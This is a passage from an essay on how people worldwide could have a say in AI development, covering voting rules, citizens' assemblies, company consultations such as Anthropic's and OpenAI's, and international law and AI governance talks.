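People also find it easier to judge situations they know. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high-school teacher. She can say a lot about the risks of putting an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she has much less to go on if a developer asks whether it matters more for a general-purpose model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. A question about the default speed of a million cars in other countries is more concrete, but still far from the farmer's daily life.

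### Combining the views

If the company asks only about speed, combining the answers is fairly easy. Most people will have a favourite speed and like other speeds less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, in that case, the middle voter's favourite can beat any other speed in a majority vote. The vote doesn't account for how much each person has at stake.

The trouble starts when someone proposes a different kind of option, such as keeping the cars fast but charging their owners and spending the money on flood defences. There are now three options, which we can call Fast, Slow and Charge. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three unnamed options, and it fits this choice:

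| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Fast | Slow | Charge |
| 4 | Fast | Charge | Slow |
| 9 | Slow | Charge | Fast |
| 4 | Charge | Fast | Slow |
| 2 | Charge | Slow | Fast |

One way to count these ballots is the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. Charge gets 25 points, Slow 24 and Fast 20, so Charge wins.

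Instant runoff instead eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its ballots to the voter's next choice. Charge has six first choices, the fewest, so it is eliminated. Four of its voters prefer Fast and two prefer Slow, so Fast wins 12 to 11.

A rule called ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Fast beats Slow by 12 to 11, Slow beats Charge by 13 to 10, and Charge beats Fast by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, Fast's win over Slow. That leaves Slow above Charge and Charge above Fast, so Slow wins.

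All three rules are reasonable, but each produces a different winner from the same ballots. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred one of the others. Asking more people doesn't help, because the results would be the same if each of the 23 voters stood for 350 million people.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. He wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking. If everyone ranks one option above another, the combined ranking should place it higher too. The order of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. When there are at least three options, the only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator. The Borda count fails the last condition. If Fast, which came last, had not been on the ballot, Charge would have lost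 to Slow by 13 to 10.

Voting can still be worthwhile. In many real elections, all three rules would pick the same winner, and Conitzer and colleagues treat Arrow's theorem as a reason to choose the rule carefully. But someone has to choose it, and a carmaker that had already seen these ballots could choose instant runoff to keep its cars fast.

AI developers often combine people's views without choosing a rule openly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. If the people disagree, the method blends their judgements in a way that Conitzer and colleagues consider opaque or flawed. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, also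 observe that alignment methods often combine values implicitly. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Baum who wrote about standing, measurement and aggregation.)

Anthropic was more open when it asked 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a model. According to Suresh and colleagues, its developers kept the principles that were widely agreed on and dropped the controversial ones. If the carmaker did the same, it would have to drop the question of speed, because people disagree about it.

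### Making the result bind

Even if the world votes for Slow, the carmaker can thank everyone for their time and leave the cars at 138 km/h.

The 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues studied gave participants little control over important decisions. All of them let people shape the user interface, but only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them influence the AI model. None let them decide against using AI. That last result partly reflects the sample, since a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have become a paper about an AI system. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that a token consultation can be worse than nothing when it replaces a more meaningful one.

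Kallina and colleagues found a wide gap between official advice and what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including governments, the UN and campaign groups. Twenty-six of the organisations encouraged developers to involve people to rebalance decision-making power. In the survey of people who work on AI, 58% said they involved others to understand their needs, and only 11% to give agency to the people affected. The most common methods were testing prototypes and testing how easy a product is to use, which usually happen after a company has decided what the product is for.

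Ten of the people surveyed also gave interviews, and eight said their company's commercial interests could conflict with what they learned from outsiders. One, who had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

Suresh and colleagues argue that general-purpose models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far the people affected can shape them. One reason is that large companies control the models and have little to gain from sharing control. The other is that developers want one model to suit every purpose and place, so they can't build it around what any particular community knows. A government or charity running the model would also face the second problem. That problem is less severe for something with a much narrower purpose, such as a car's default speed.

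More recent work describes the same lack of power. *The urban right to AI* (2026) observes that in many participatory projects, experts define the problem, choose how to measure success and control later updates. The public can give feedback but has no right to decide. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "participation ledger", which would link each contribution to the changes that followed from it and show who was speaking for somebody else. Everyone could then see whether the carmaker had ignored the vote, but a reluctant company would change its cars only if it also faced a legal or commercial penalty.

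No world authority can impose that penalty. A national government can regulate cars on its own roads, but it answers to its own voters, who include many car owners and few farmers from other countries' flood plains.

### Where participation works

Defenders of participatory AI can reply that no serious proposal involves asking everyone about every setting. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, recommends starting with the people a system is most likely to harm. Their input does not represent everyone, but it leads to specific changes that protect other people too. She worries that if developers consult the general public instead, the views of people with little at stake may dilute the concerns of those with a lot.

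Asking the people affected works best when they form an identifiable group. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* describes a researcher called Sean, who builds AI tools for farmers. Many of them feared that new technology would disrupt their way of working, so he brought in agricultural advisers to mediate. He asked the farmers what they needed before he designed anything, let them try the model, and improved it in response to their complaints. This is his own account, but his task was clearly simpler than the carmaker's because he could visit the people affected, they knew far more about farming than he did, and he could change the model himself.

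*Participatory, not Punitive* (2026) describes another local case, in which students in a design class drew up recommendations for AI policy. A teacher can easily find the students and explain why the subject matters to them. Even so, the paper warns that participation takes a lot of time and resources, may not scale easily across institutions, and can burden people with work they have no training for. Teachers also have power over their students, which can make it hard for students to speak freely.

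For general-purpose models, Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation away from the underlying model. Groups within one field, such as healthcare, would create shared data, tests and rules. A clinic could then use these to decide with its patients whether to use a particular tool. In one example, patient organisations collect recordings of different dialects to make a program for transcribing doctors' appointments work for more people. Each clinic can still refuse to use the program. The examples are hypothetical, though the researchers discussed them with experts in each field.

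A city could treat driverless taxis the same way. It could ask the residents of a street how fast the taxis should go there and write the answer into the company's permit. None of the six steps looks very hard in that case. The residents can also see the cars, so they will notice if the company doesn't comply.

The climate effect is harder to handle locally, but Young's advice still helps a little. The carmaker could begin with farmers' organisations on flood plains, which know more than it does about how floods affect a harvest. But the carmaker would still choose which organisations to hear and what to do with their answers. Young accepts that the methods that give people the most power are hard to apply to commercial AI, which affects countless communities across large areas.

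Companies could remove some of the barriers. They could bring outsiders in before they settle a product's purpose, allow more time for projects, and pay people for taking part. Platforms could let users refuse to supply training data without leaving. Kallina and colleagues doubt that companies will do much of this voluntarily and suggest that the law should require them to involve people from the start.

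### What money and technology could fix

The obstacles differ a good deal in how easily anyone could remove them:

| Step | What money or technology could do | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding people | Predict more precisely where the harm will fall | People who do not exist yet |
| Reaching them | Reach nearly everyone alive, with interviewers, phones and translators | People who do not exist yet |
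| Informing them | Explain the choice well and pay people for their time | Small children, and effects that nobody can foresee |
| Learning their views | Ask more often and in more ways | Views that depend partly on the questions |
| Combining the views | Count billions of ballots quickly | The choice of a rule |
| Making the result bind | Show whether the company obeyed | The power to make it obey |

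Better translation and cheaper interviews, perhaps with AI doing much of the work, could lower organisers' costs. They would do less to reduce the hour that each person has to give up, and would not help with choosing a voting rule. A government could make a result binding at modest cost and without any new technology, if it were willing.

The cost of people's time is enough to rule out asking everyone about most settings in a car, but not about an ASI. An hour of everybody's time would cost $41 billion, or $500 for each of the 82 million deaths expected from a 1% risk. Governments spend far more to prevent a death on the roads. The money would be well spent if the answers had a reasonable chance of making the project safer. But people would have to judge a system that nobody had yet seen in operation, and no government or international body has promised to enforce what they decide.

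## Asking a sample of the world's population

A carmaker that cannot pay everyone in the world for an hour of their time could still pay a thousand people chosen at random from the whole world. Their answers would probably come close to the answers all 8.2 billion people would have given. At $5 an hour, their time would cost $5,000 instead of $41 billion.

The most thorough way to do this is a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror a population. The organisers decide which population that should be, then draw people at random, usually within groups, so that, for example, women get half the seats if they make up half the population. The members read briefing material, question experts, and discuss the problem in small groups with a facilitator. At the end they vote or write recommendations.

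People answer an ordinary opinion poll without first studying or discussing the subject. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, participants do both, and they fill in the same questionnaire before and after so that researchers can see how their views changed.

### Why a thousand people are enough

Suppose a share p of the population favours slower cars, and the carmaker asks n people drawn at random. In about 95% of such draws, the share of the sample that favours slower cars will differ from p by less than

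margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is widest when opinion divides evenly, where it is 3.1 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 people. The formula doesn't include the size of the population, which matters only when the sample is a large part of it. In a town of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has a margin of 2.9 points, only slightly smaller than for the whole world.

A small group also gives its members a reason to pay attention. In a vote among 1,000 people on an evenly balanced question, each has about a one-in-40 chance of deciding the result, compared with one in 100,000 among six billion. If the vote could avert a 1% risk of death from an ASI, taking part would be worth about $2,500 to each member, or 500 hours of work at $5 an hour, instead of about a dollar. If the vote were about the default speed of a car, the average person would still have only 1.4 cents a year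 at stake. The organisers would have to pay her to take part, but they could afford to.

Real assemblies cost much more than their members' time. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, the 2021 Global Assembly on climate received nearly $1 million in funding, or about $10,000 for each of its 100 members. At that rate, an assembly of 1,000 would cost $10 million. Choosing the slower setting for a million cars would leave the world $61 million a year better off, so one such assembly could be worth its cost. An assembly about a setting with less than $10 million at stake would not be.

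The margin of 3.1 points accounts only for chance in who is selected. A larger sample doesn't help if some people have no chance of selection. Suppose that 60% of internet users want slower cars but only 30% of everyone else does. With a quarter of the world offline, the true figure is 52.5%. An online sample would give an answer near 60% whether it had a thousand members or a million.

### People whom the draw misses

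A sample can be accurate about the world and still contain nobody from the places in most danger. Tuvalu, a low-lying country in the Pacific, has roughly 10,000 people, and a rising sea may threaten it more than any other country. In a global sample of 1,000, the expected number of members from a nation of that size is

1,000 × 10,000 / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0012

so there is about a 0.1% chance that it will have any member at all. Larger samples improve the margin of error much faster than they bring in small nations:

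| People drawn | Margin of error | Cost of an hour each | Chance of anyone from a nation of 10,000 | Chance of anyone from a nation of 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.8 points | $500 | 0.01% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | $5,000 | 0.1% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | $50,000 | 1.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | $5 million | 70% | Nearly 100% |

Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) note in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* that the lottery for the 2021 assembly missed Haiti, the Bahamas, Puerto Rico and the Pacific islands, which they count among the territories that climate change affects most. The Pacific island states have about 13 million people between them, most of them in Papua New Guinea, so a random draw of 100 people from the world's population would include nobody from these states about 85% of the time.

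A lottery also has to leave out anyone who cannot take part. The 2021 assembly matched its members' ages to the world's population aged 15 and over, and no lottery can select people who are not yet born.

### Giving the most affected more seats

Organisers can guarantee seats to small, threatened nations by oversampling, which means selecting more people from a group than its share of the population would justify. In an assembly of 1,000, each seat represents 8.2 million people. If a nation of 10,000 gets one seat, each of its citizens has 820 times the average person's chance of being selected.

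Pollsters have a standard way to draw extra people from a small group and still keep the final count equal, which is to give each member of that group less weight. Suppose that people on flood plains are 1% of the world's population, and the carmaker gives them 100 of the 1,000 seats. Of these 100 members, 90 want slower cars. Of the other 900, 432 (48%) do.

The slower setting wins with 52% if every member has one vote, but loses with 48% if the organisers weight the votes to match each group's share of the population. Weighting raises the margin of error for the whole sample only slightly, from 3.1 to 3.2 points. The margin for the flood-plain group alone falls from about 31 points, with ten members, to about 10 points.

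Oversampling people on flood plains, then giving each of their votes less weight, gives them more chance to speak without giving them more voting power. The chance to speak matters in an assembly because members can persuade one another. A single member from Tuvalu would sit in one small group, and most of the assembly might never hear her.

Without the weights, each flood-plain resident has about 11 times as much influence as anyone else. Under Angell and Huseby's criterion, which gives people votes in proportion to their stakes, that would be fair if each resident's stake were also about 11 times as large. Curato and colleagues suggest that future assemblies consider a similar principle, giving the most say to the people a decision affects most deeply. Somebody would have to estimate those stakes before the draw. With an ASI, nearly everyone's life is at stake, so a simple lottery with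 equal votes is easier to defend.

### Two global assemblies

The 2021 Global Assembly was the first citizens' assembly for the whole world. Civil-society organisations held it around COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, and asked its members how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. An algorithm picked 100 points on the map, favouring places where many people live. The points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India. One was in Azerbaijan, so the assembly had a member from the country where the village girl in Bostrom's example lives.

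An organisation near each point then looked for four to six candidates. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, recruiters mostly talked to people in the street or knocked on doors, to avoid favouring people with a phone or a formal address. A second lottery chose 100 members from the 675 candidates, to match the world's population by gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

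The evaluation by Curato and colleagues describes a less orderly recruitment process. (Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees.) Pandemic rules prevented door-knocking in many places, and one recruiter in a Latin American city thought approaching strangers was too dangerous. Some recruiters used their own networks instead, and some members described their recruiter as a friend, although the recruitment rules required at least two degrees of separation. People with links to local campaign groups probably had a better chance of being selected than their neighbours.

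The assembly did reach people whom an online survey would miss. Local hosts supplied internet access, translation and payment. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her translator, then returned for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. The lottery also ignored who had caused the warming, so people who had never owned a car had the same chance of a seat as people who owned three.

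Members came from very different backgrounds, but the range of opinions in their discussions was narrower than in public debate. Nearly a third had said before the assembly that climate change was not a global crisis, yet nobody in the discussions the evaluators studied denied it. Deep criticism of capitalism was also missing, and members said little about adapting to a warmer world, though this matters a great deal to poor countries. Curato and colleagues suspect that the expert committee was partly responsible, because it had focused the material on cutting emissions and what governments could do within five years. Many members treated the assembly as a class, with the facilitator as their teacher.

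The members wrote a People's Declaration, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, endorsed the assembly. Its organisers spoke at five events in the part of COP26 reserved for accredited delegates. But no public authority had commissioned the assembly or promised to respond, and two of the organisers later wrote that its effect on the conference was probably limited.

Its successor met online for a total of 42 hours from 17 January to 14 March 2026. The 105 members considered what changes, if any, people should make to how they grow, share and eat food so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, the new lottery capped the number of members from each country and region, required members from at least 60 countries, and gave people in the most climate-vulnerable countries a slightly better chance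 of selection. This oversampling was far smaller than the 820-fold advantage that would guarantee Tuvalu a seat among 1,000.

The members agreed on 22 "Calls to Action". Each received at least 85% support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), by Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, one of the organisers. One call is for governments to tie at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to sustainable practice. Support for phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly, and people from livestock-farming communities were among those who changed their minds.

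Majorities of 85% are too large to be explained by chance in who was selected. But the members spent 42 hours listening to the same experts and to one another, so their votes were not independent. A different 105 people, hearing other experts, might have reached different conclusions. Organisers could test this by running several separate assemblies on the same question at the same time.

The link to governments was stronger than in 2021, at least on paper. Brazil, which presided over the COP30 climate conference, launched a "Citizens' Track" connected to the assembly. A PR Newswire press release, *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025), promised ordinary citizens a "direct, formal role" in international climate policy. Wilson writes more cautiously that whether governments listen is "up to them". The organisers presented the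 results at London Climate Action Week in June, as Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports. The next UN climate conference, COP31, ended without agreement on an overall decision, according to Common Dreams' *'COP31 Was a Colossal Failure'*.

One organiser told International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, that the assembly works closely with COP but does not depend on it for success. An independent assembly can choose its own questions, but nobody is obliged to respond to its conclusions. South Korea has taken the opposite approach at the national level. Segye Ilbo's *강금실 글로벌기후환경대사 “한국 기후시민회의, 세계 기후대응의 새 모델* (2026) describes a permanent climate assembly that parliament wrote into law and that began work in May 2026. It can offer opinions to the government, but people living in other countries, such as a farmer in Bangladesh, could not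 sit in it.

### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have consulted samples of the public since at least 2023. In a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic had 1,000 American adults vote on principles for a model. It ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes the aim as a constitution that set out the public's principles. Participants wrote more than 1,100 of the proposed statements themselves. Roughly half the ideas in the resulting list were also in the one Anthropic had written.

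Anthropic trained a research model on the public's list. It was about as capable as a model trained on the company's list and showed less social bias on a standard test. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial model, Claude. Participants did not have to be Anthropic's customers, but they all lived in the United States, and the company decided what to adopt.

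OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international consultation. About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them from the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

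The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Spec, using a reasoning model to help with some of them. After an internal review, the company adopted some proposals, postponed others and set the rest aside. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

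The participants varied in how much they used AI, so they may have included people who rarely or never use chatbots. But the task gave them little opportunity to speak as outsiders. Someone who ranks four replies to a request for a political message is judging which reply is best for the person who asked, not what happens to an election when a million people send such messages. OpenAI acknowledges this gap, and its staff considered the risk of mass manipulation during the internal review. The public had some influence over how a chatbot treats its user, but people outside the conversation had to rely on the company to consider their interests.

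In its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asks broader questions, such as whether people trust AI and how it is changing their daily lives. People can answer these without using AI themselves. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that the project held seven rounds in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In one round, about AI agents that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, nearly half the respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. Most also held the builders mainly responsible, rather than users or regulators, according to *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*.

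The project describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe. The sample can't be fully representative if people answer online, because a quarter of the world is offline. The project has no commercial AI model of its own to change, so its results matter only when a company or government decides to use them.

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run deliberative polls with AI companies. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Meta commissioned on generative AI. Tech Policy Press reports that 1,500 people from six countries took part in two forums on chatbots and agents, and that they were open to many uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but added that the company was still working out how best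 to use what it heard. Meta had committed to listening to participants, but it remained free not to do what they recommended.

A later forum included competing companies. *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026) reports that 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents for a group made up of Meta, Microsoft, DoorDash, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. The two countries have about 22% of the world's population. An announcement by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, describes the purpose as gathering public feedback, which gives the public much less power than letting it decide. Involving six companies at once makes a company that follows the public's advice less likely to lose customers to a rival that ignores it.

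Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab came closer to the concerns of non-users in October 2025, when it held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, rather than generative AI. Someone who applies for a job or a loan may never use the program that rejects her. But the poll had only 202 participants nationally and 52 from Colorado, so even with perfect random selection the margins of error would be about 7 and 14 points.

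None of these consultations asked a sample of the world's population about the development of an ASI, but a global citizens' assembly on AI might. In 2024, the British group Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation published five options for such an assembly, which Longterm Wiki summarises. They range from an independent assembly to a panel of citizens that reviews the results of governments' AI summits.

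### Whether everyone else should accept the result

Suppose an assembly of 1,000 people votes for slower cars. People outside the assembly had no vote, and many of them may disagree. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that they have no good reason to defer to the assembly's decision.

She objects that although a random sample resembles the population when it first meets, its members then study and talk for weeks, and many of them change their minds. By the end, they know more than the population but no longer share its views.

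The 29-point shift on animal farming is an example. Wilson gives only the size of the change, but suppose 50 of 100 members opposed the phase-down at the start and 21 at the end. A woman outside the assembly who opposes it can't tell whether she would have been among the 29 who changed their minds or the 21 who didn't. The result gives her a reason to look at the evidence again, but not much reason to obey a conclusion she still rejects.

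Although she defers to her doctor without studying medicine, she has less reason to defer to an assembly. She and her doctor both want her to get well, while the members of an assembly may care more than she does about forests and less about farmers' jobs. She also can't vote them out. Organisers could help by publishing how people in different situations voted. If most livestock farmers in the assembly changed their minds, a livestock farmer elsewhere would have more reason to think that she would have too. An assembly of 105 has too few farmers to show this reliably, which is another reason to hold larger ones.

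Lafont thinks citizens' assemblies should continue, but to inform public debate, challenge bad policies, and show where people's views would change if they knew more, while the public keeps the final decision. Ireland's assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion worked roughly this way, because both questions then went to referendums. Tubiana and Toni, in *The Case for a Global Climate Assembly*, cite them as successes. There is no world referendum, though, and holding one would incur the $41 billion cost that the sample was meant to avoid.

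Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, is much more willing to give assemblies power. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that elections favour people who are ambitious, confident and well connected, whereas a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve. She argued in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a group whose members think differently can solve problems better than a group of similar experts, because its members are less likely to share blind spots. A lottery is a good way to assemble such a group. It also makes lobbying harder, since the carmaker can't know in advance whom to influence.

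The equal chance of being selected is worth much less on a global scale. If a country of five million people draws a new assembly of 100 every year, someone who lives there for 70 years has about a one-in-700 chance of serving. If the world draws 1,000 people every year, that chance is about one in 117,000. Nearly everyone will never be selected, so Lafont's objection is stronger.

The 2021 assembly also complicates the argument from diversity. Its members came from 49 countries, but they all worked from the same expert material, and whole lines of argument never came up. A lottery can select people who think differently, but the organisers can still narrow what they discuss. Letting members choose some of the experts and part of the agenda would reduce this influence.

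Landemore's case is more persuasive when one compares the lottery with the current situation. A few companies decide whether to develop an ASI, and a farmer in Bangladesh has no chance of taking part in the decision. She has good reason to prefer a sample of the world that would probably include about 20 people from her country. Lafont could accept that comparison and still deny that 1,000 people may consent to a risk of death on behalf of everyone else.

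One compromise would let an assembly delay the launch of an ASI but not approve it. If the members refused, the company would have to wait while governments and the wider public took up the question. If they agreed, everyone else would keep the right to object. A refusal is less final than a launch, so it needs less authority, although the members would still have to consider the people who might die because of a delay. The assembly would also need the backing of a government that could make the company wait, which none of the global assemblies or company consultations has had.

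## Representation and protection through law

Governments can make a company wait, and nearly everyone has a government. A farmer in Bangladesh who worries about an American AI company cannot vote in the United States, but she can complain to her own member of parliament. If enough of her neighbours do the same, her foreign ministry may raise the matter in Washington or at the United Nations. If that persuades the American government, it can make a rule the company must obey.

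Small countries have had some success using international law on climate change. Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 330,000 people, led the campaign for the UN to ask the International Court of Justice what states must do about it. The court answered in July 2025 that states must try to prevent serious harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. Its opinion is not binding, but other courts can rely on it.

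States also represent people whom a lottery would miss. Tuvalu has one seat in the UN General Assembly for its 10,000 people, and India has one for more than 1.4 billion. Per person, Tuvalu has about 140,000 times as many seats as India.

### Where the route through governments fails

The farmer's government has to care about her complaint and have something to bargain with. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%, according to a UN scientific panel's estimate cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). These two governments could regulate most advanced AI development themselves, while the other 191 UN members have to persuade them. The European Union (EU) can at least set conditions for selling in its large market, but Bangladesh has much less to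 bargain with.

Many people also have little influence over their own government. Children cannot vote, and refugees usually cannot vote where they live. Nearly three-quarters of the world's people live in autocracies, according to V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden.

Even a responsive government may want something different from AI than its citizens do. Before its first dialogue on AI governance, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means acquiring the skills, computers and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. The respondents were not a random sample, but a citizen who cares mainly about safety cannot assume that her foreign ministry does too.

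Rivalry between the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, is a further obstacle. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI. The Chinese side dismissed the concern as academic and changed the subject to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for restrictions as "a trap". Still, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

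### Who took part in the talks of 2026

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July, came closest to including every country. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) gives a co-chair's figures of 170 countries and more than 4,000 participants. By either count, more than 20 UN member states were absent.

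The two countries with most of the computing power did not send their leaders. A White House science adviser spoke for the United States, and China's ambassador in Geneva gave remarks that the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had already said in February that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI.

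In an announcement carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the UN acknowledged that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in the rules. It claimed that the dialogue "corrects that imbalance". That seems too generous, because although governments got an equal chance to speak, the meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs and no binding rules.

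The governments also disagreed about what to protect. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Access to the technology was the theme most likely to lead to commitments. The UN will hold a second session in New York in May 2027 but has not yet authorised any after that.

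*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, was asked how poorer countries could get more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". For now, the farmer's government can speak for the farmer at the UN, but the UN makes no decisions about AI companies that her government could influence.

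The United States and China have a separate arrangement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, after a summit in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The name is misleading because the American government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The two countries also plan a channel to warn each other of dangerous incidents. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

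That month President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement. Such talks might protect everyone, but about four in five people live outside the two countries and have no representative at the talks.

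The White House accord of 29 September involved even fewer people. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The companies promise to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, have an internal team check the controls, hire an external auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee these measures. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method.

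The accord described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Basu sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The companies promise to look for dangers to outsiders, but nobody represents outsiders when a company decides how much danger to accept.

### Notice across a border

Environmental law gives some foreigners a more definite role. The Espoo Convention of 1991, whose members are mostly European, requires a country to notify its neighbours before it approves a listed project that is likely to cause significant harm across a border. The list includes oil refineries, motorways and large power stations.

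The neighbouring government then decides whether to take part. If it does, people in the areas likely to be harmed get an opportunity to comment equivalent to that of people in the country where the project is. The country that wants the project must take "due account" of their comments and explain its decision, but it can still go ahead. If the two governments disagree about whether significant harm is likely, the neighbour can ask for an independent inquiry.

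The Aarhus Convention of 1998 directly gives people the right to request environmental information, comment on major projects and go to court if a government breaks the rules. Environmental groups have these rights too. A country may not discriminate by citizenship or place of residence, so a German can use the rights in Britain without the German government's help. Comments do not bind the government, but the chance of losing in court gives it a reason to take them seriously. People therefore have a weak say in the decision, which is more than just having their interests considered.

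Britain approved Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in south-west England, in March 2013. It did not notify other countries, because it judged that significant harm abroad was unlikely. An Irish environmental group and a German member of parliament complained. In 2016 the committee that oversees the Espoo Convention found that Britain should have notified its neighbours, because nobody could rule out that a major accident would cause significant harm abroad. The committee for the Aarhus Convention found that Britain had not properly informed the German public. People in Germany and several other countries were able to comment in 2017, four years after the approval, but construction continued.

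Neither convention would help the farmer much with a foreign car's emissions. Bangladesh belongs to neither, and the Espoo Convention covers only impacts that are "not exclusively of a global nature", whereas the warming from carbon dioxide is global.

In 2009 the Federated States of Micronesia, a Pacific country, used Czech environmental law to ask for a role in a decision about Prunéřov II, a Czech coal power station whose owner wanted to extend its life. The Czech environment ministry commissioned a review, which found that the renovated plant would be less efficient than the best available technology allowed. The minister resigned in March 2010 under pressure to approve the project quickly. The ministry approved it a few weeks later, but required the owner to offset some of the emissions. Micronesia's involvement made the decision harder and probably improved the terms.

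### What an AI version would need

An Espoo Convention for AI would need a definite trigger, a decision that comments could still affect, and some way to check compliance. Parts of this already exist:

| What environmental law has | Closest equivalent for AI | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of projects that may need notice | Developers must notify the EU when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations | Agreement outside the EU |
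| A permit that the government has not yet granted | Up to 30 days' voluntary access for the US government before release | A permit |
| An office in each country to receive the notice | The planned US–China incident channel | Staff, thresholds and 191 other countries |
| An assessment that foreigners can read | Companies' own safety reports | A common method and independent checks |
| Courts and compliance committees | National courts | Access for people abroad |

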